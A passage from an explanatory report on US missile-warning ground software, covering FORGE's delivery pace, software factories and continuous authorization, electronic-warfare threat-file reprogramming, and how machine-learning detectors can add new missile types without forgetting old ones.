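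Release 23-1 changed the computers but, as far as is publicly known, not how the system detects missiles. According to the Space Force, in Satellite Evolution, it replaced obsolete hardware and moved the old programs onto virtual machines, software that imitates a computer so that old programs can run on new equipment. This should make later security updates less disruptive. SatNews' *SSC's SBIRS Baseline Release control authority transferred to Space Operations Command* (2024) reported on 18 April that the release still went through a trial period before acceptance.

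Blocks 10 and 20 came about 32 months apart, and release 23-1 followed almost 56 months after Block 20. The two FORGE deliveries were only about 17 months apart, but Delivery 1 was mainly a new platform, so the shorter gap does not necessarily mean that changes to missile detection sped up. The next release after Block 20 with a clearly described change to how the software searches satellite data for missiles was FORGE Delivery 2, 73 months later.

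The real gap was probably shorter. Block 20 was also called "baseline release 18-1", and if the numbers stand for a year and a sequence, the Space Force may well have issued several releases between 18-1 and 23-1 without publicizing them. Engineers may also have added signatures of new missiles without a major release. But FORGE Delivery 2 went to the 11th Space Warning Squadron, and FORGE is not due to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron's strategic warning mission until early 2027. For that mission, the last clearly documented improvement in detecting launches could be seven and a half years old when FORGE takes over.

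The Space Force does not appear to have announced another FORGE acceptance in 2026. Combat Forces Command's acceptance of the radar in December 2025 seems to be the latest for a missile warning system. The command accepted only the warning function at first, and ExecutiveGov reported that acceptance of the radar's other function, tracking objects in orbit, would follow after more trials. Splitting the decision let crews use the warning function without waiting for those trials.

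The main public change to the satellites in 2026 was the retirement of the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September, which Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. A year earlier, FORGE was still processing their data, and its programme leader, Groller, told Sodders that turning off any sensor degrades current operations. Having fewer satellites also means fewer views of each launch, so a detector trained on the old mix of views would face a small distribution shift. Engineers could at least prepare for this shift by replaying old recordings without the retired satellites' data.

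### The Cheyenne Mountain display upgrade

The quickest project with a published schedule was the display upgrade, not a detector. Newell reported that the military declared an urgent joint need for the upgrade and that the programme office completed it in 18 months. Raytheon built the software in 10 of those months, for $3.2 million. Newell does not account for the other eight, which presumably went on contracting, testing and installation. The office then sent the software to about 50 other users around the world.

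The project's lead engineer said the system had about three million lines of code and the team had about 100 people. If they had all worked full-time for ten months, $3.2 million would have covered only $3,200 per person per month, so many must have worked part-time or been paid from another budget. Most of the code probably existed already. The project is therefore better evidence of how fast a team can change an existing system than of how fast it can build a new one.

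Raytheon gained some of its speed by "abridging some of the more time-consuming operational checks". Newell does not say which ones. Raytheon delivered a minimum viable product, the smallest usable version, and improved it afterwards.

This was a real risk in Cheyenne Mountain, where test data on a live display caused the alarm of November 1979. But the old software was risky too. The upgrade was meant to ensure that the computers could "read and display all messages they receive", which suggests that they had been unable to read some. A slower project would have prolonged the period in which a genuine warning might not have been displayed properly.

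Abridged checks are harder to justify for a detector than for a display. A tester can send a display every type of message in the specification and look at the result, but nobody can write down every brightness curve that a new missile might produce.

### FORGE in four parts

FORGE began as one large programme. In 2023, after the system's complexity caused problems, the Space Force split FORGE into four smaller programmes.

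| Part | Job | Main companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The hardware, operating system and shared platform for the other software | Raytheon, then SciTec | First accepted in April 2024 |
| Processing | Finds and tracks missiles in sensor data | SciTec | Accepted in September 2025 |
| Command and control | Operates the satellites | BAE Systems | Fully working in 2028, on the 2025 forecast |
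| Relay ground stations | Receive the satellites' data and pass them on | Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Peraton | Contracts awarded in May 2025 |

Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, describes SciTec's processing programs as applications that run on the framework, like apps on a phone. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) is the source for the satellite control forecast and the relay station awards, which are worth up to $244.2 million over five years.

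Engineers who retrain a detector should be able to replace one processing application without changing the satellite controls or relay stations. According to Space Operations Command, Delivery 2 came in containers, which package each program with the supporting files it needs. Engineers can therefore swap one program without changing the files that another depends on. SciTec has a separate contract for processing applications specific to each sensor. If each sensor has its own detector, a bad update to one might leave the others working.

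This is a clear improvement on the entangled software of NORAD's 427M computers. It also shortens testing, since testers can concentrate on the new application and its connections. But when the Space Force replaces the framework, it changes the software that every application depends on.

The partition stops a new detector from altering other programs' code, but those programs still act on the detector's output. If the new version reports twice as many faint hot spots, the program that links spots into tracks might join unrelated ones or fall behind, though its own code is unchanged. Engineers therefore have to test the whole chain, from the raw image to the finished warning, even after changing a single application.

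The division also keeps a delay in one part from holding up the others. The Space Force is preparing a temporary control system, called Next-Gen Interim Operations, so that the next generation of warning satellites will not have to wait for FORGE's control system. Col. Rob Davis, who then oversaw the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment* that this was to avoid "depend[ing] too much on FORGE".

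The satellites are late as well. *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reported that the first launch had slipped to March 2026 at the earliest. In October 2026, Albon described the Space Force as still preparing to field its new architecture. Until the new sensors are in orbit, engineers can train detectors for them only on simulations or on converted data from older satellites.

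### How fast FORGE has been

FORGE's first round of data processing software took 37 to 61 months, depending on the starting point. SciTec won the production contract in August 2022, and the Space Force accepted the result on 23 September 2025, 37 months later. Including the 12-month prototype competition before the contract, the work took 49 months. Counting from the first FORGE contract in August 2020, new processing took 61 months to reach a crew. In 1981 NORAD gave 64 months as the typical time for an upgrade to its computers. The efforts differ too much in scope for a strict comparison, but FORGE's first round was not obviously faster.

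Later rounds should be quicker because the platform and the contracts now exist. In early 2025 Davis expected to deliver upgrades once or "a couple times a year", and the second FORGE delivery arrived roughly when Space Force officials had forecast, at the end of that summer. In October 2025 SciTec (2025) promised four more major operational milestones within 24 months, an average of one every six months. If they were evenly spaced, two would have been due before the end of October 2026. The lack of a publicly reported acceptance in 2026 doesn't prove that SciTec is late, because the company did not promise even spacing and a milestone might not be an acceptance.

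The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has been less optimistic than the programme's managers. DefenseScoop reported its 2023 finding that key pieces of FORGE might not be ready until after 2025, which proved correct for satellite control and for the move into the strategic warning mission. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon as a whole "continues to struggle to deliver technologies quickly and within budget". Among its concerns was that some programmes with immature technology had entered a fast acquisition route meant for projects that take no more than five years. Groller told Sodders that FORGE's managers had considered staying on that route "in perpetuity", because they never expect the software to be finished. That expectation makes sense for software that detects missiles, because other countries will keep building new ones. The five-year limit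 suits equipment that the Pentagon can finish and hand over.

### What SciTec claims for its machine learning

SciTec's announcement is the clearest public statement that US missile warning software includes machine learning. Matt McHugh, the company's senior adviser on FORGE, said it was delivering "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every level of the processing. He said this was dramatically increasing the system's sensitivity, so it could detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them longer. He also said the company could now "continuously deliver enhancements into the operational system".

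SciTec published this claim ten days after announcing that Firefly Aerospace intended to buy it, so it had good reason to sound confident. The Space Force's announcements support part of the claim. Officials report better accuracy and faster detection but give no figures, and nobody quoted in the announcements mentions machine learning.

McHugh also does not say what the machine learning does. It might clean up images, discard false tracks or help crews sort through data, while hand-set rules still determine whether a launch has happened and what type it is. In that case, FORGE would use machine learning without having a learned detector.

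Greater sensitivity is not necessarily an improvement either. Lowering a detector's threshold lets it catch more launches but also causes more false alarms, and an engineer could truthfully call that a dramatic increase in sensitivity. To prove that the detector itself has improved, SciTec would have to show that it catches more missiles at the same false alarm rate. The company has not published its detection rate or its false alarm rate, and they may be classified.

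It is also unclear what "continuously" means. The Space Force's rules normally require an acceptance decision for a change that improves performance, but only two FORGE acceptances are public. The company may be delivering small improvements that count as patches, or the Space Force may be accepting changes at a low level without announcing them. Either would be legitimate, but outsiders cannot tell how many of these changes affect missile detection.

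No independent evaluation supplies the missing information. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has a chapter on the SBIRS mobile ground stations but none on FORGE. Across the Pentagon, DOT&E judged testing fully adequate for 16 of the 26 systems it evaluated that year. It faulted the others for reasons that included fielding systems early without operational testing and testing versions that were not representative of those fielded. The second problem could easily arise with software that changes every few weeks, because crews may be using a different version by the time testers publish their results.

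The Air Force's then acting space acquisition chief has warned of comparable problems with some of the satellites that will feed FORGE. In a signed internal document from January 2026, described in News Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* (2026), the official criticised the low-orbit satellite programme for a strategy that "prioritises delivery to operations over assured performance" and warned of a high probability that engineers would discover critical defects only after launch. FORGE's developers can correct defects more easily because they can replace faulty software on the ground, but they will have to interpret whatever data the satellites send.

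### Inside a software factory

A software factory is a team with a shared, largely automated process for building, testing and releasing software. SciTec runs most of its FORGE work from one in Boulder, Colorado. The company has not described its process in detail, but such factories generally work in much the same way. For a retrained detector, the steps would look like this:

1. An engineer submits the new weights and any changed code to a central store, which records who changed what.
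2. A build server assembles the program from approved components and lists every component it used.
3. Automated tools look for known security flaws, and regression tests check that old functions still work.
4. If the version passes, the server adds a cryptographic signature. Changing a single bit of the file afterwards would invalidate it.
5. The factory installs the signed version on a test system, and then on the live system once the responsible officials agree.
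6. Monitoring software watches the live system for intrusions, crashes and unusual behaviour.

The list of components and the signature protect the supply chain. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used open-source component, the factory can look up which of its products use that component, rebuild them and rerun the tests the same day. A traditional programme might need weeks just to find out whether it was affected.

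The same automation makes the factory a valuable target. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Space Force's Implementation of Software Assurance* (2024) points out that an attacker who gets into a development environment could insert malicious code before the software reaches the field. The build server might then sign that code along with everything else. In 2026, DOT&E recommended that the Pentagon assess the cybersecurity of software factories as well as their products. For a learned detector, the assessment would need to cover the store of training data, because a signature proves that nobody has altered the weights since the server signed them, but not that the training examples were labeled correctly.

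The best measures of a software factory would be how often it releases software, how many releases it has to withdraw, and how long a finished change waits before a crew can use it. None of these figures is public for Boulder. The visible result is one accepted delivery, 37 months after the contract. The Space Force's own best-known factory, Kobayashi Maru, writes command-and-control software for space operations, so it is a limited guide to how the approach would work for missile warning.

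There is even less evidence from nuclear command. The Air Force bans continuous delivery for nuclear critical software, so the most sensitive programs cannot use it. The Cheyenne Mountain upgrade used agile methods, with frequent small improvements, but Newell does not mention a software factory. Of the deliveries, the SBIRS mobile ground stations have the clearest link to nuclear command. According to Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture*, they support the Nuclear Command and Control System and can operate through every phase of a conflict. Space Systems Command does not credit a software factory for them, and they arrived slowly. In 2019 the Air Force planned an operational assessment no later than 2021, but acceptance came in April 2025.

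### Continuous authorization to operate

For a traditional authorization to operate, the programme office documents its security controls, assessors check them, and an authorizing official signs an approval that lasts up to three years. After a significant change, they may have to repeat part of this work. A software factory that can produce a release every two weeks loses most of its speed advantage if each release waits months for a signature.

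Under a continuous authorization, the authorizing official assesses the process that produces the software rather than each release. In a February 2022 memo, the Pentagon set three main conditions: the programme must continuously monitor its security controls, actively defend the system against attacks, and build its software through an approved process with supply chain protections. Later releases made through this process need no separate authorization. The official remains responsible and can withdraw the approval if the risk becomes too high.

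The inspector general's audit shows how the paper method can fail. The auditors looked at three software components in the next generation of warning satellites, on a contract that had already cost more than $7 billion. Air Force guidance required the programme office to review its protection plan every year, but the office had not consistently updated the plan or submitted it for approval since October 2020. As a result, officials might not have known what risks they were accepting. Automated monitoring could keep such a record up to date without relying on anyone to revise a document. The auditors found that the contractor had inspected the code and compared it with lists of known flaws, so the lapse was partly one of record-keeping. The public version of the audit redacts the main finding.

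Officials describe FORGE as built for continuous integration and delivery, but they don't mention a continuous authorization in their announcements. FORGE may have one, or it may have an ordinary authorization broad enough to allow frequent changes.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 the Pentagon launched the Software Fast Track initiative, meant to speed up approval by having suppliers provide lists of their components and evidence from outside assessors. That September it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases running from design to operations. It makes automation and continuous monitoring standard, and encourages officials to rely on each other's security assessments instead of repeating them. In December, Congress added the timelines for authorizations in Section 1521 of the defence act.

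These changes seem to have altered the method and pace of security approval more than the basic decision, which still requires an official to accept the risk of each system. DOT&E still referred to the older Risk Management Framework in March 2026, and the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would standardise it across the services.

DOT&E also wants to use evidence from security approvals, contractor testing and early use in its own evaluations. This could save time, as the shared test period did for Block 20. The evidence would help most in judging whether software can survive a cyberattack, the main weakness of the systems DOT&E rated as not fully survivable in 2025. It would help little in judging whether a detector recognises a solid-fuel missile.

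### A secure detector can still miss a missile

A retrained detector could miss many launches of a new missile even if it comes from approved components, has a valid signature, contains no known security flaw and runs smoothly according to monitoring. A missed launch does not look like an intrusion or a crash, because the program processes the data, finds no match and reports nothing, as it does when there is no launch.

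A continuous authorization therefore does not show that a detector still works, and the Pentagon's security officials do not claim that it does. People are mistaken if they take "continuously authorized" to mean that someone has approved every aspect of each release.

The factory can help with detection if the programme office adds suitable tests. Before each release, the server could replay thousands of recorded launches and harmless events, and reject any version that misses too many launches or raises too many false alarms. Replaying them overnight is inexpensive and would probably catch most cases where retraining has made the detector worse at recognising familiar missiles. This would be much better than occasional testing by hand.

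It would work much less well for a missile with only three recorded flights. A detector that misses 63 per cent of launches would still catch all three about one time in twenty. A factory makes it easy to train many versions and keep whichever one passes. If engineers try 20 versions, each that bad, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.37^3)^{20} \approx 0.65$$

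Versions trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower than 65 per cent, though still higher than one in twenty. The engineers could not tell a version that passed by luck from a good one. The usual remedy is to keep some test data from the developers, much as the Air Force keeps its checkers' methods for nuclear weapon software from them, but three flights provide hardly any data to hold back.

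During the trial period for the first FORGE acceptance, SatNews reported, the framework handled real events and performed "in family with the legacy system", meaning about as well as the old one. That was a sensible test for a new platform, which had to run the mission without making it worse. But a new detector could pass the same test while missing the same missiles as the old one.

Someone outside the factory should therefore decide separately whether each release detects missiles well enough, using realistic threat data that the developers have not seen. DOT&E would be a natural overseer, but it has lost staff. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that DOT&E officers told GAO they now cover more programmes, often outside their expertise. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach the field with "undocumented shortfalls",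 though it did not identify a case of this. With fewer outside testers, more of the work falls to the Space Force's own testers and the squadrons, who would have to judge a growing number of releases with the same few recordings of new missiles.

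## Updating threat data apart from the program in electronic warfare

Military aircraft have the same problem as warning satellites, because the radars and missiles that threaten them keep changing. The US Air Force therefore divides the software for its aircraft's defences in two. The operational flight program processes the sensor data and compares it with a library of known threats, which is kept in a separate file called mission data. When a foreign radar changes its signal, engineers can revise the file within days without changing the program. The Space Force may add missile signatures to its detectors in a similar way, but no public document seems to describe this.

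Engineers can update the threat library separately from the program because they can read its entries. In a radar warning receiver, which alerts a pilot to hostile radars, an entry might give a frequency of 9.3 gigahertz and a pulse every 500 microseconds. A learned detector stores this kind of information in its weights, so engineers would have to design it differently to make its threat data separately updatable.

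### From a changed signal to a new file

The Department of the Air Force's manual for this work is *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021). It was still in force in March 2026, when a fighter wing in Korea issued its own supplement under the same title.

If a foreign air defence radar starts sending its pulses faster, intelligence agencies record the signal and enter it in a shared database. A squadron in Texas runs software that compares new recordings with stored values and flags emitters that are new or have changed. Aircrews can also start the process by reporting that their equipment misread a signal.

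The reprogramming centre asks intelligence analysts whether the change is real or a measurement error, but starts work without waiting for their reply. Its engineers analyse how the change affects each type of equipment and test it in a laboratory. They may conclude that nothing needs to be done, or that pilots only need to change their tactics. Otherwise they revise the mission data or the program, or recommend new hardware.

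The centre also has to tell units what is wrong with their equipment and suggest what to do until a fix arrives. Patriot crews did not get a precise message of this kind in February 1991.

If the centre decides on a new file, its engineers draw on data about American and commercial emitters as well as foreign ones, so that the equipment can also recognise harmless signals. They test the file in the laboratory, using real equipment, a computer simulation or analysis, and test it in flight if necessary. They then post the file on a classified network, with a message explaining the effects of loading it and of not loading it. The major command authorises its units to load the file, but the local commander makes the final decision. Units report back within three working days of finishing.

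The time allowed depends on the priority.

| Priority | Typical situation | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Combat, with lives or national security at risk | The centre works around the clock and releases the change within 24 hours |
| Urgent | A crisis, with the success of missions at risk | The change reaches units within 72 hours |
| Routine | Minor faults in normal conditions | The change goes into a scheduled update |

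These time limits are goals, and the command and the centre can negotiate a longer time for a complicated urgent change. The limits run from when somebody validates the need for the change, so they exclude the time taken to notice the new signal. The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), an earlier version of the rules, required participants in annual exercises to record the time between the main steps. Those records would show how often the centres meet their goals, but none appear to be public.

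The Air Force saves time partly by treating changes to mission data differently from changes to the program. A change to mission data alone does not count as a modification of the aircraft, so nobody has to submit a modification proposal. In an emergency, the centre can send out a new file before checking that it works with the equipment that ground crews use to load it. Changes to the program always need that check. The nuclear weapon rules, by contrast, count data files as software.

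The emergency shortcut makes sense for a fighter squadron because pilots flying with an outdated threat file might be shot down that night. In a missile warning detector, however, an untested entry could cause a false report of an attack to reach the president.

Electronic warfare engineers also have far more data than missile warning engineers. A radar has to transmit to work, so intelligence agencies can record it many times, whereas a new missile may have flown only a few times. Wars provide still more data. DefenseScoop's *Air Force unit works to reprogram electronic warfare system on F-16s* (2024) reports that an American squadron helped reprogram the F-16s that Denmark and the Netherlands gave Ukraine, and then received combat data from them it could use to improve later files.

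### A missile detector tested on the bench

The electronic warfare system most similar to a warning satellite's detector is the AN/AAR-57, which protects US Army helicopters from shoulder-launched missiles. Its sensors detect ultraviolet light from a missile's exhaust. If its software classifies a signal as an approaching missile, the system releases countermeasures such as flares automatically because the crew would react too slowly.

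R&D World's *Army collaboration produces new test station for missile warning system* (2014) describes how the Army tests software updates before sending them to more than 1,000 missile warning units. Engineers load the new software into a standard unit connected to its usual sensors. The test station feeds simulated threat data to the sensors, records the unit's response and compares it with the correct one. The Georgia Tech Research Institute and the Army built three stations as part of a programme that moved responsibility for the software from the manufacturer to the Army. Nearly 60 of the institute's researchers worked on the project at various stages. They had to reverse-engineer some components from the 1990s because the documentation no longer existed.

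Testing on real hardware can expose faults that a simulation on an ordinary computer would not show, such as a processor that falls behind when several threats appear at once. But the missiles in these tests are still simulated, so if engineers misjudge how bright a new missile's exhaust is, the unit can pass every test and still fail to detect the real missile.

Engineers could not put a warning satellite on a bench, but they could feed recorded or simulated images into a copy of its ground system. The Army's station is a good model for that. It is weaker evidence for separating data from the program, because R&D World mentions only "software updates" and does not say whether the threat data are in a separate file.

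### The F-35's mission data

A separate threat file can become slow to produce, as with the F-35 fighter. The aircraft's mission data load specifies what the sensors search for and how they identify what they find. DOT&E said in its fiscal year 2020 report that a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida makes one load for each major region where the aircraft might fight, and another for training and operational tests.

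In 2017 the laboratory began work on a load for a new version of the aircraft's program. In its *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* chapter for that year, DOT&E expected a fully verified load to take 12 to 15 months, which it attributed to cumbersome tools, outdated hardware and the late arrival of the new program. The Pentagon had planned $45 million for upgrades in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, but the programme office never started the contracts. When the laboratory finally bought better signal generators, it needed a new authorization to operate, which DOT&E expected to take another year.

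By 2020 each of the laboratory's two test lines could simulate radar signals on eight channels, up from three, but a 2014 study by the programme office had recommended 16 to 20. With too few channels, engineers can't reproduce the crowded signals of a modern air defence, so a load might work in the laboratory and then confuse one radar with another in combat. Flight tests of new loads could have caught some of these errors, but the programme office had reduced or eliminated funding for them.

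DOT&E expected the laboratory to "continue to fall further behind" deliveries of the aircraft's software, though it did not count the overdue loads. One reason is that the data partly depend on the program. The laboratory's tools worked only with particular versions of the program, and aircraft with different hardware needed separate support. If a fleet has four hardware configurations and might fight in six regions, engineers could have to maintain 24 loads. A warning network with several generations of satellites could have the same problem.

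Production has probably become faster since then. According to Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025), a mission data file typically takes three months to produce, and a Navy team finished one early for a squadron aboard the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*. Three months is still much longer than 72 hours, but a scheduled file contains many fixes and design changes, while an urgent one might correct a single entry.

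The Air Force still wants faster reprogramming. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes an evaluation of a new process designed for wartime deadlines. In December 2024 Col. Larry Fenner, who commands the wing responsible for this work, was looking for tools to automate it but said he was "not sold yet" on those he had seen (*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). By September 2025 he was describing the wing's support for operations as "nonstop" (Breaking Defense, 2025).

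Security is another concern, because anyone who altered a file in the laboratory could affect every aircraft that loaded it. Testers began assessing the laboratory's cybersecurity in fiscal year 2024, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* chapter for that year.

There seems to be no newer public figure for the backlog. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026, covers the aircraft's software, which is in a worse state than its mission data. The latest version for the older aircraft had been in flight tests for more than 45 months and had not reached combat units. Operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on it in a year, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E (2024) had already found that trying to release new software every six months delayed new capabilities instead of speeding them up.

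The Navy delivered its threat file to the carrier squadron while this version of the program was stuck in testing. If the threat data had been part of the program, the squadron might have had to wait years or fly with software that didn't work properly.

### What changes when an engineer adds a missile

A detector that matches tracks against templates is well suited to a separate file. As before, let $D_k$ measure how badly a track fits the template for missile type $k$, so that the smallest value wins. If an engineer adds type $n+1$ to a library of $n$ types, a track gets a different label only if

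$$D_{n+1} < \min(D_1, \dots, D_n)$$

and the new fit is close enough to count. Every track whose label changes becomes the new type. The new entry can't make the software confuse two of the older missiles, and it can't make a known missile disappear. It can still attract harmless objects and cause false alarms, but engineers can replay their recordings and list exactly which ones it has captured. They can also read the template and notice, for example, that its burn time contradicts what intelligence agencies know about the motor.

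None of this holds when engineers retrain a neural network, and even a very simple learned detector shows why. Such a detector could multiply two measurements by two weights, add the results, and report a launch if the score is above 1. The measurements are relative to an average, so they can be negative. The weights start at 2 and −1, so it misses a new missile with the measurements (1, 2). A training step then adds a quarter of each measurement to its weight, which changes the weights to 2.25 and −0.5.

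| Object | Measurements | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New missile | (1, 2) | 0 | 1.25 |
| Gas flare | (1, 1.2) | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| Older missile | (0.3, −0.5) | 1.1 | 0.925 |

The detector now catches the new missile, but it also reports the gas flare as a launch and misses an older missile it used to catch. All three scores depend on the same two weights. A real network has far more weights and a more complicated formula, but it also uses the same weights for different missiles. Some training methods limit the damage to old classes, but they don't confine the changes to new labels as a template library does.

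Shipping the weights as a separate file would therefore achieve little. The program would not change and the file would load quickly, but engineers would have to retest the detector's response to every known missile.

### A fixed network with a replaceable table

Engineers can recover part of the benefit by splitting the detector at a different point. They train a network, called a feature extractor, to turn each track into a short list of numbers, say 64, so that tracks from the same missile type give similar lists. Then they freeze the network. For each known type, they average the lists from its recorded flights and store the result as a row in a table. The detector assigns a new track to the type with the nearest row, or to none if the nearest row is too far away.

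To add a missile, engineers run its recorded flights through the frozen network and add one row to the table. They don't retrain the network or change the existing rows, which restores the template library's guarantee that a track's label can change only to the new type. The network could stay in the certified baseline for years while the table changed as often as mission data.

Updating the table can fail because the extractor learned only what distinguished the missiles in its training data. Suppose a new missile differs from a harmless rocket only in a slight flicker of its plume, and flicker didn't help tell objects apart in that data. The extractor may ignore the flicker and give both objects the same 64 numbers. No row in the table can then separate them, so engineers have to retrain the extractor. This is most likely with the missiles that differ most from earlier ones, for which a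 quick update would be most valuable. Updating the table also can't help if an earlier stage of the software has discarded a dim plume as background.

Scarce flights cause trouble even with a good extractor. If each of the 64 numbers varies independently between flights with standard deviation $s$, the average squared distance between a new flight and a row based on $n$ earlier flights is

$$64\,s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

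For a familiar missile with 200 recordings this is about $64s^2$, but for a missile with three it is about $85s^2$, because three flights give a poor estimate of the average. A cutoff that rejects 5 per cent of the familiar missile's launches would reject about half of the new one's. Engineers could loosen the cutoff for the new row, but it would then accept more harmless objects. In practice, the numbers would be partly correlated, so the effect would probably be smaller. The formula also leaves out a possible bias, since a row built from three steep test flights might not match an attack on a normal path.

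A row is also harder to check than a template. Engineers can confirm which recordings went into it and measure which tracks it captures, but its 64 numbers have no units or names, so a row made from the wrong recording by mistake would look as plausible as the right one.

Eventually the extractor has to change, for instance when satellites with different sensors come into service. The new extractor gives different numbers for the same track, which makes every row useless. Engineers must then rebuild the whole table from stored recordings and test the detector on every missile again. If they have not kept the recordings of an older missile, they cannot rebuild its row.

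## Adding a new missile type to a trained detector without losing the old ones

When a frozen network can't separate a new missile from harmless rockets, engineers have to change its weights while keeping its ability to recognise the old missiles. Class-incremental learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. Engineers train a model in stages, each with examples of new classes but few or none from old classes. After each stage, the model has to recognise every class introduced so far.

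Radar researchers have tried many such methods, and on public data the best lose little accuracy on the old classes. The methods are mainly for engineers who can't store old data or can't retrain from scratch. The US military can probably do both for missile warning, so retraining on the whole archive may often be the better choice. Even with full retraining, the new detector will get some cases wrong that the old one got right.

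### Why training on the new missile alone erases the old ones

A typical learned detector computes a score $z_k$ for each missile type and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1. Training reduces the loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct type. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k & \text{if } k \neq y \end{cases}$$

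Each training step raises the score of the correct missile type and lowers all the others. With a mixed set of recordings, these changes balance out because each type is the correct answer some of the time. If engineers train only on a new missile, the old types are never the correct answer, so every step lowers their scores. After enough steps, the detector labels nearly everything as the new missile, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

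Shared weights do further damage. If engineers take a training step of size $\eta$ on the new missile, the loss on an old missile changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

where each $g$ is a gradient, the list of slopes of that missile's loss with respect to the weights. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the step helps both missiles. When they point in opposite directions, it hurts the old one.

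This is why the two-weight detector described earlier stopped detecting the older missile. With measurements of (0.3, −0.5) for that missile and (1, 2) for the new one, the training step changed the older missile's score by 0.25 × (0.3 × 1 − 0.5 × 2) = −0.175. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) gives an upper limit on expected forgetting that also depends on gradient alignment, and the limit is lower when earlier and later tasks move the weights in the same direction.

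### Five ways to protect the old classes

The most direct remedy is replay. Engineers keep some old recordings and train on them together with the new ones:

$$L = \sum_{\text{new data}} \ell + \sum_{\text{stored examples}} \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one recording. The old types are then sometimes the correct answer again. The best-known early method, iCaRL, dates from 2017. Another method from that year, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), uses the stored examples to check each training step. If a step would increase the loss on the examples from any earlier stage, GEM changes its direction until it no longer does.

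Engineers who are not allowed to keep old recordings can train a second network to generate imitations of them. Huang, Gao and Akbari (2025) did this for radar images in *Distribution Modeling and GenAI-Assisted Projection for SAR Incremental Learning*. They found that the usual bell curve fitted the images' brightness poorly because very bright points were too common, so they used a more flexible distribution. Missile tracks generated this way would carry the same kind of risk as simulated ones.

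Distillation needs no old recordings at all. Engineers keep a copy of the old detector, run it on the new missile's tracks, and train the new detector to give the old types the same relative scores as the copy does:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda T^2 \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{\text{old}}}{T}\right) \Big\| \, \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{\text{new}}}{T}\right)\right)$$

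Here $z^{\text{old}}$ and $z^{\text{new}}$ are the two detectors' scores for the old types, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, $T$ evens out the probabilities so that low scores also count, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. Li and Hoiem introduced this approach in 2017 as Learning without Forgetting. Its weakness is that the two detectors have to agree only on tracks of the new missile. If that missile burns solid fuel, their agreement is weak evidence of how the new detector treats a liquid-fuelled one.

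A third approach penalises changes to important weights. In elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues also published in 2017, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$ and $F_i$ is its importance. Engineers estimate $F_i$ from how strongly the weight affects the old detector's probabilities on old data, so they need to store only one extra number per weight.

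In the two-weight detector, each weight's importance for detecting the older missile is proportional to the square of the matching measurement, which is 0.09 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. The penalty for changing the second weight is therefore nearly three times the penalty for the same change to the first. If the second weight stayed at −1, training could raise the first from 2 to 3.1. The new missile would then score 1.1 and the older one 1.43, so the detector would catch both, but the gas flare would score 1.9 and cause a false alarm.

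Better training would not solve this, because a detector with only two weights cannot classify all three objects correctly. To catch the new missile and reject the flare, it needs a positive second weight and a first weight below 1. The older missile then scores less than 0.3, so the detector misses it.

Engineers can make room by adding parts to the network. A 2021 method called DER freezes the existing feature extractor and adds a complete new one at each stage, which makes the network grow quickly. An adapter is a much smaller addition. If $h$ is the list of numbers that the frozen extractor produces for a track, adapters change it to

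$$h' = h + \sum_j \omega_j \, W_{\text{up},j} \, \varphi(W_{\text{down},j} \, h)$$

Each adapter shortens the list, applies a simple nonlinear function $\varphi$ and expands the result to the original length. The $\omega_j$ are the adapters' shares, which add up to 1. An adapter that shortens a list of 512 numbers to 32 has about 33,000 weights, compared with 11 million in the extractor. *Residual Subspace Prototype Constraint for SAR Target Class-Incremental Recognition* (2026) also uses small adapters for each new task.

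The last approach leaves the extractor alone and changes only the classifier that reads its output. The table of averages described earlier is the simplest version. *IncSAR* (2024) calculates a better classifier with a formula:

$$P = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C, \qquad G = \sum h h^{\top}, \qquad C = \sum h y^{\top}$$

where $h$ is the extractor's output for an example, after a fixed random expansion, and $y$ marks its correct class. Because $G$ and $C$ are sums, engineers can add the new missile's terms without having the old recordings. For a given $\lambda$, they get exactly the classifier they would have got from all the data at once, so this layer forgets nothing. But $G$ mixes all the classes together, and adding one missile changes the scores of every other type. The formula therefore gives up the table's guarantee that a track's label can change only to the new type.

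### How the methods did on radar targets

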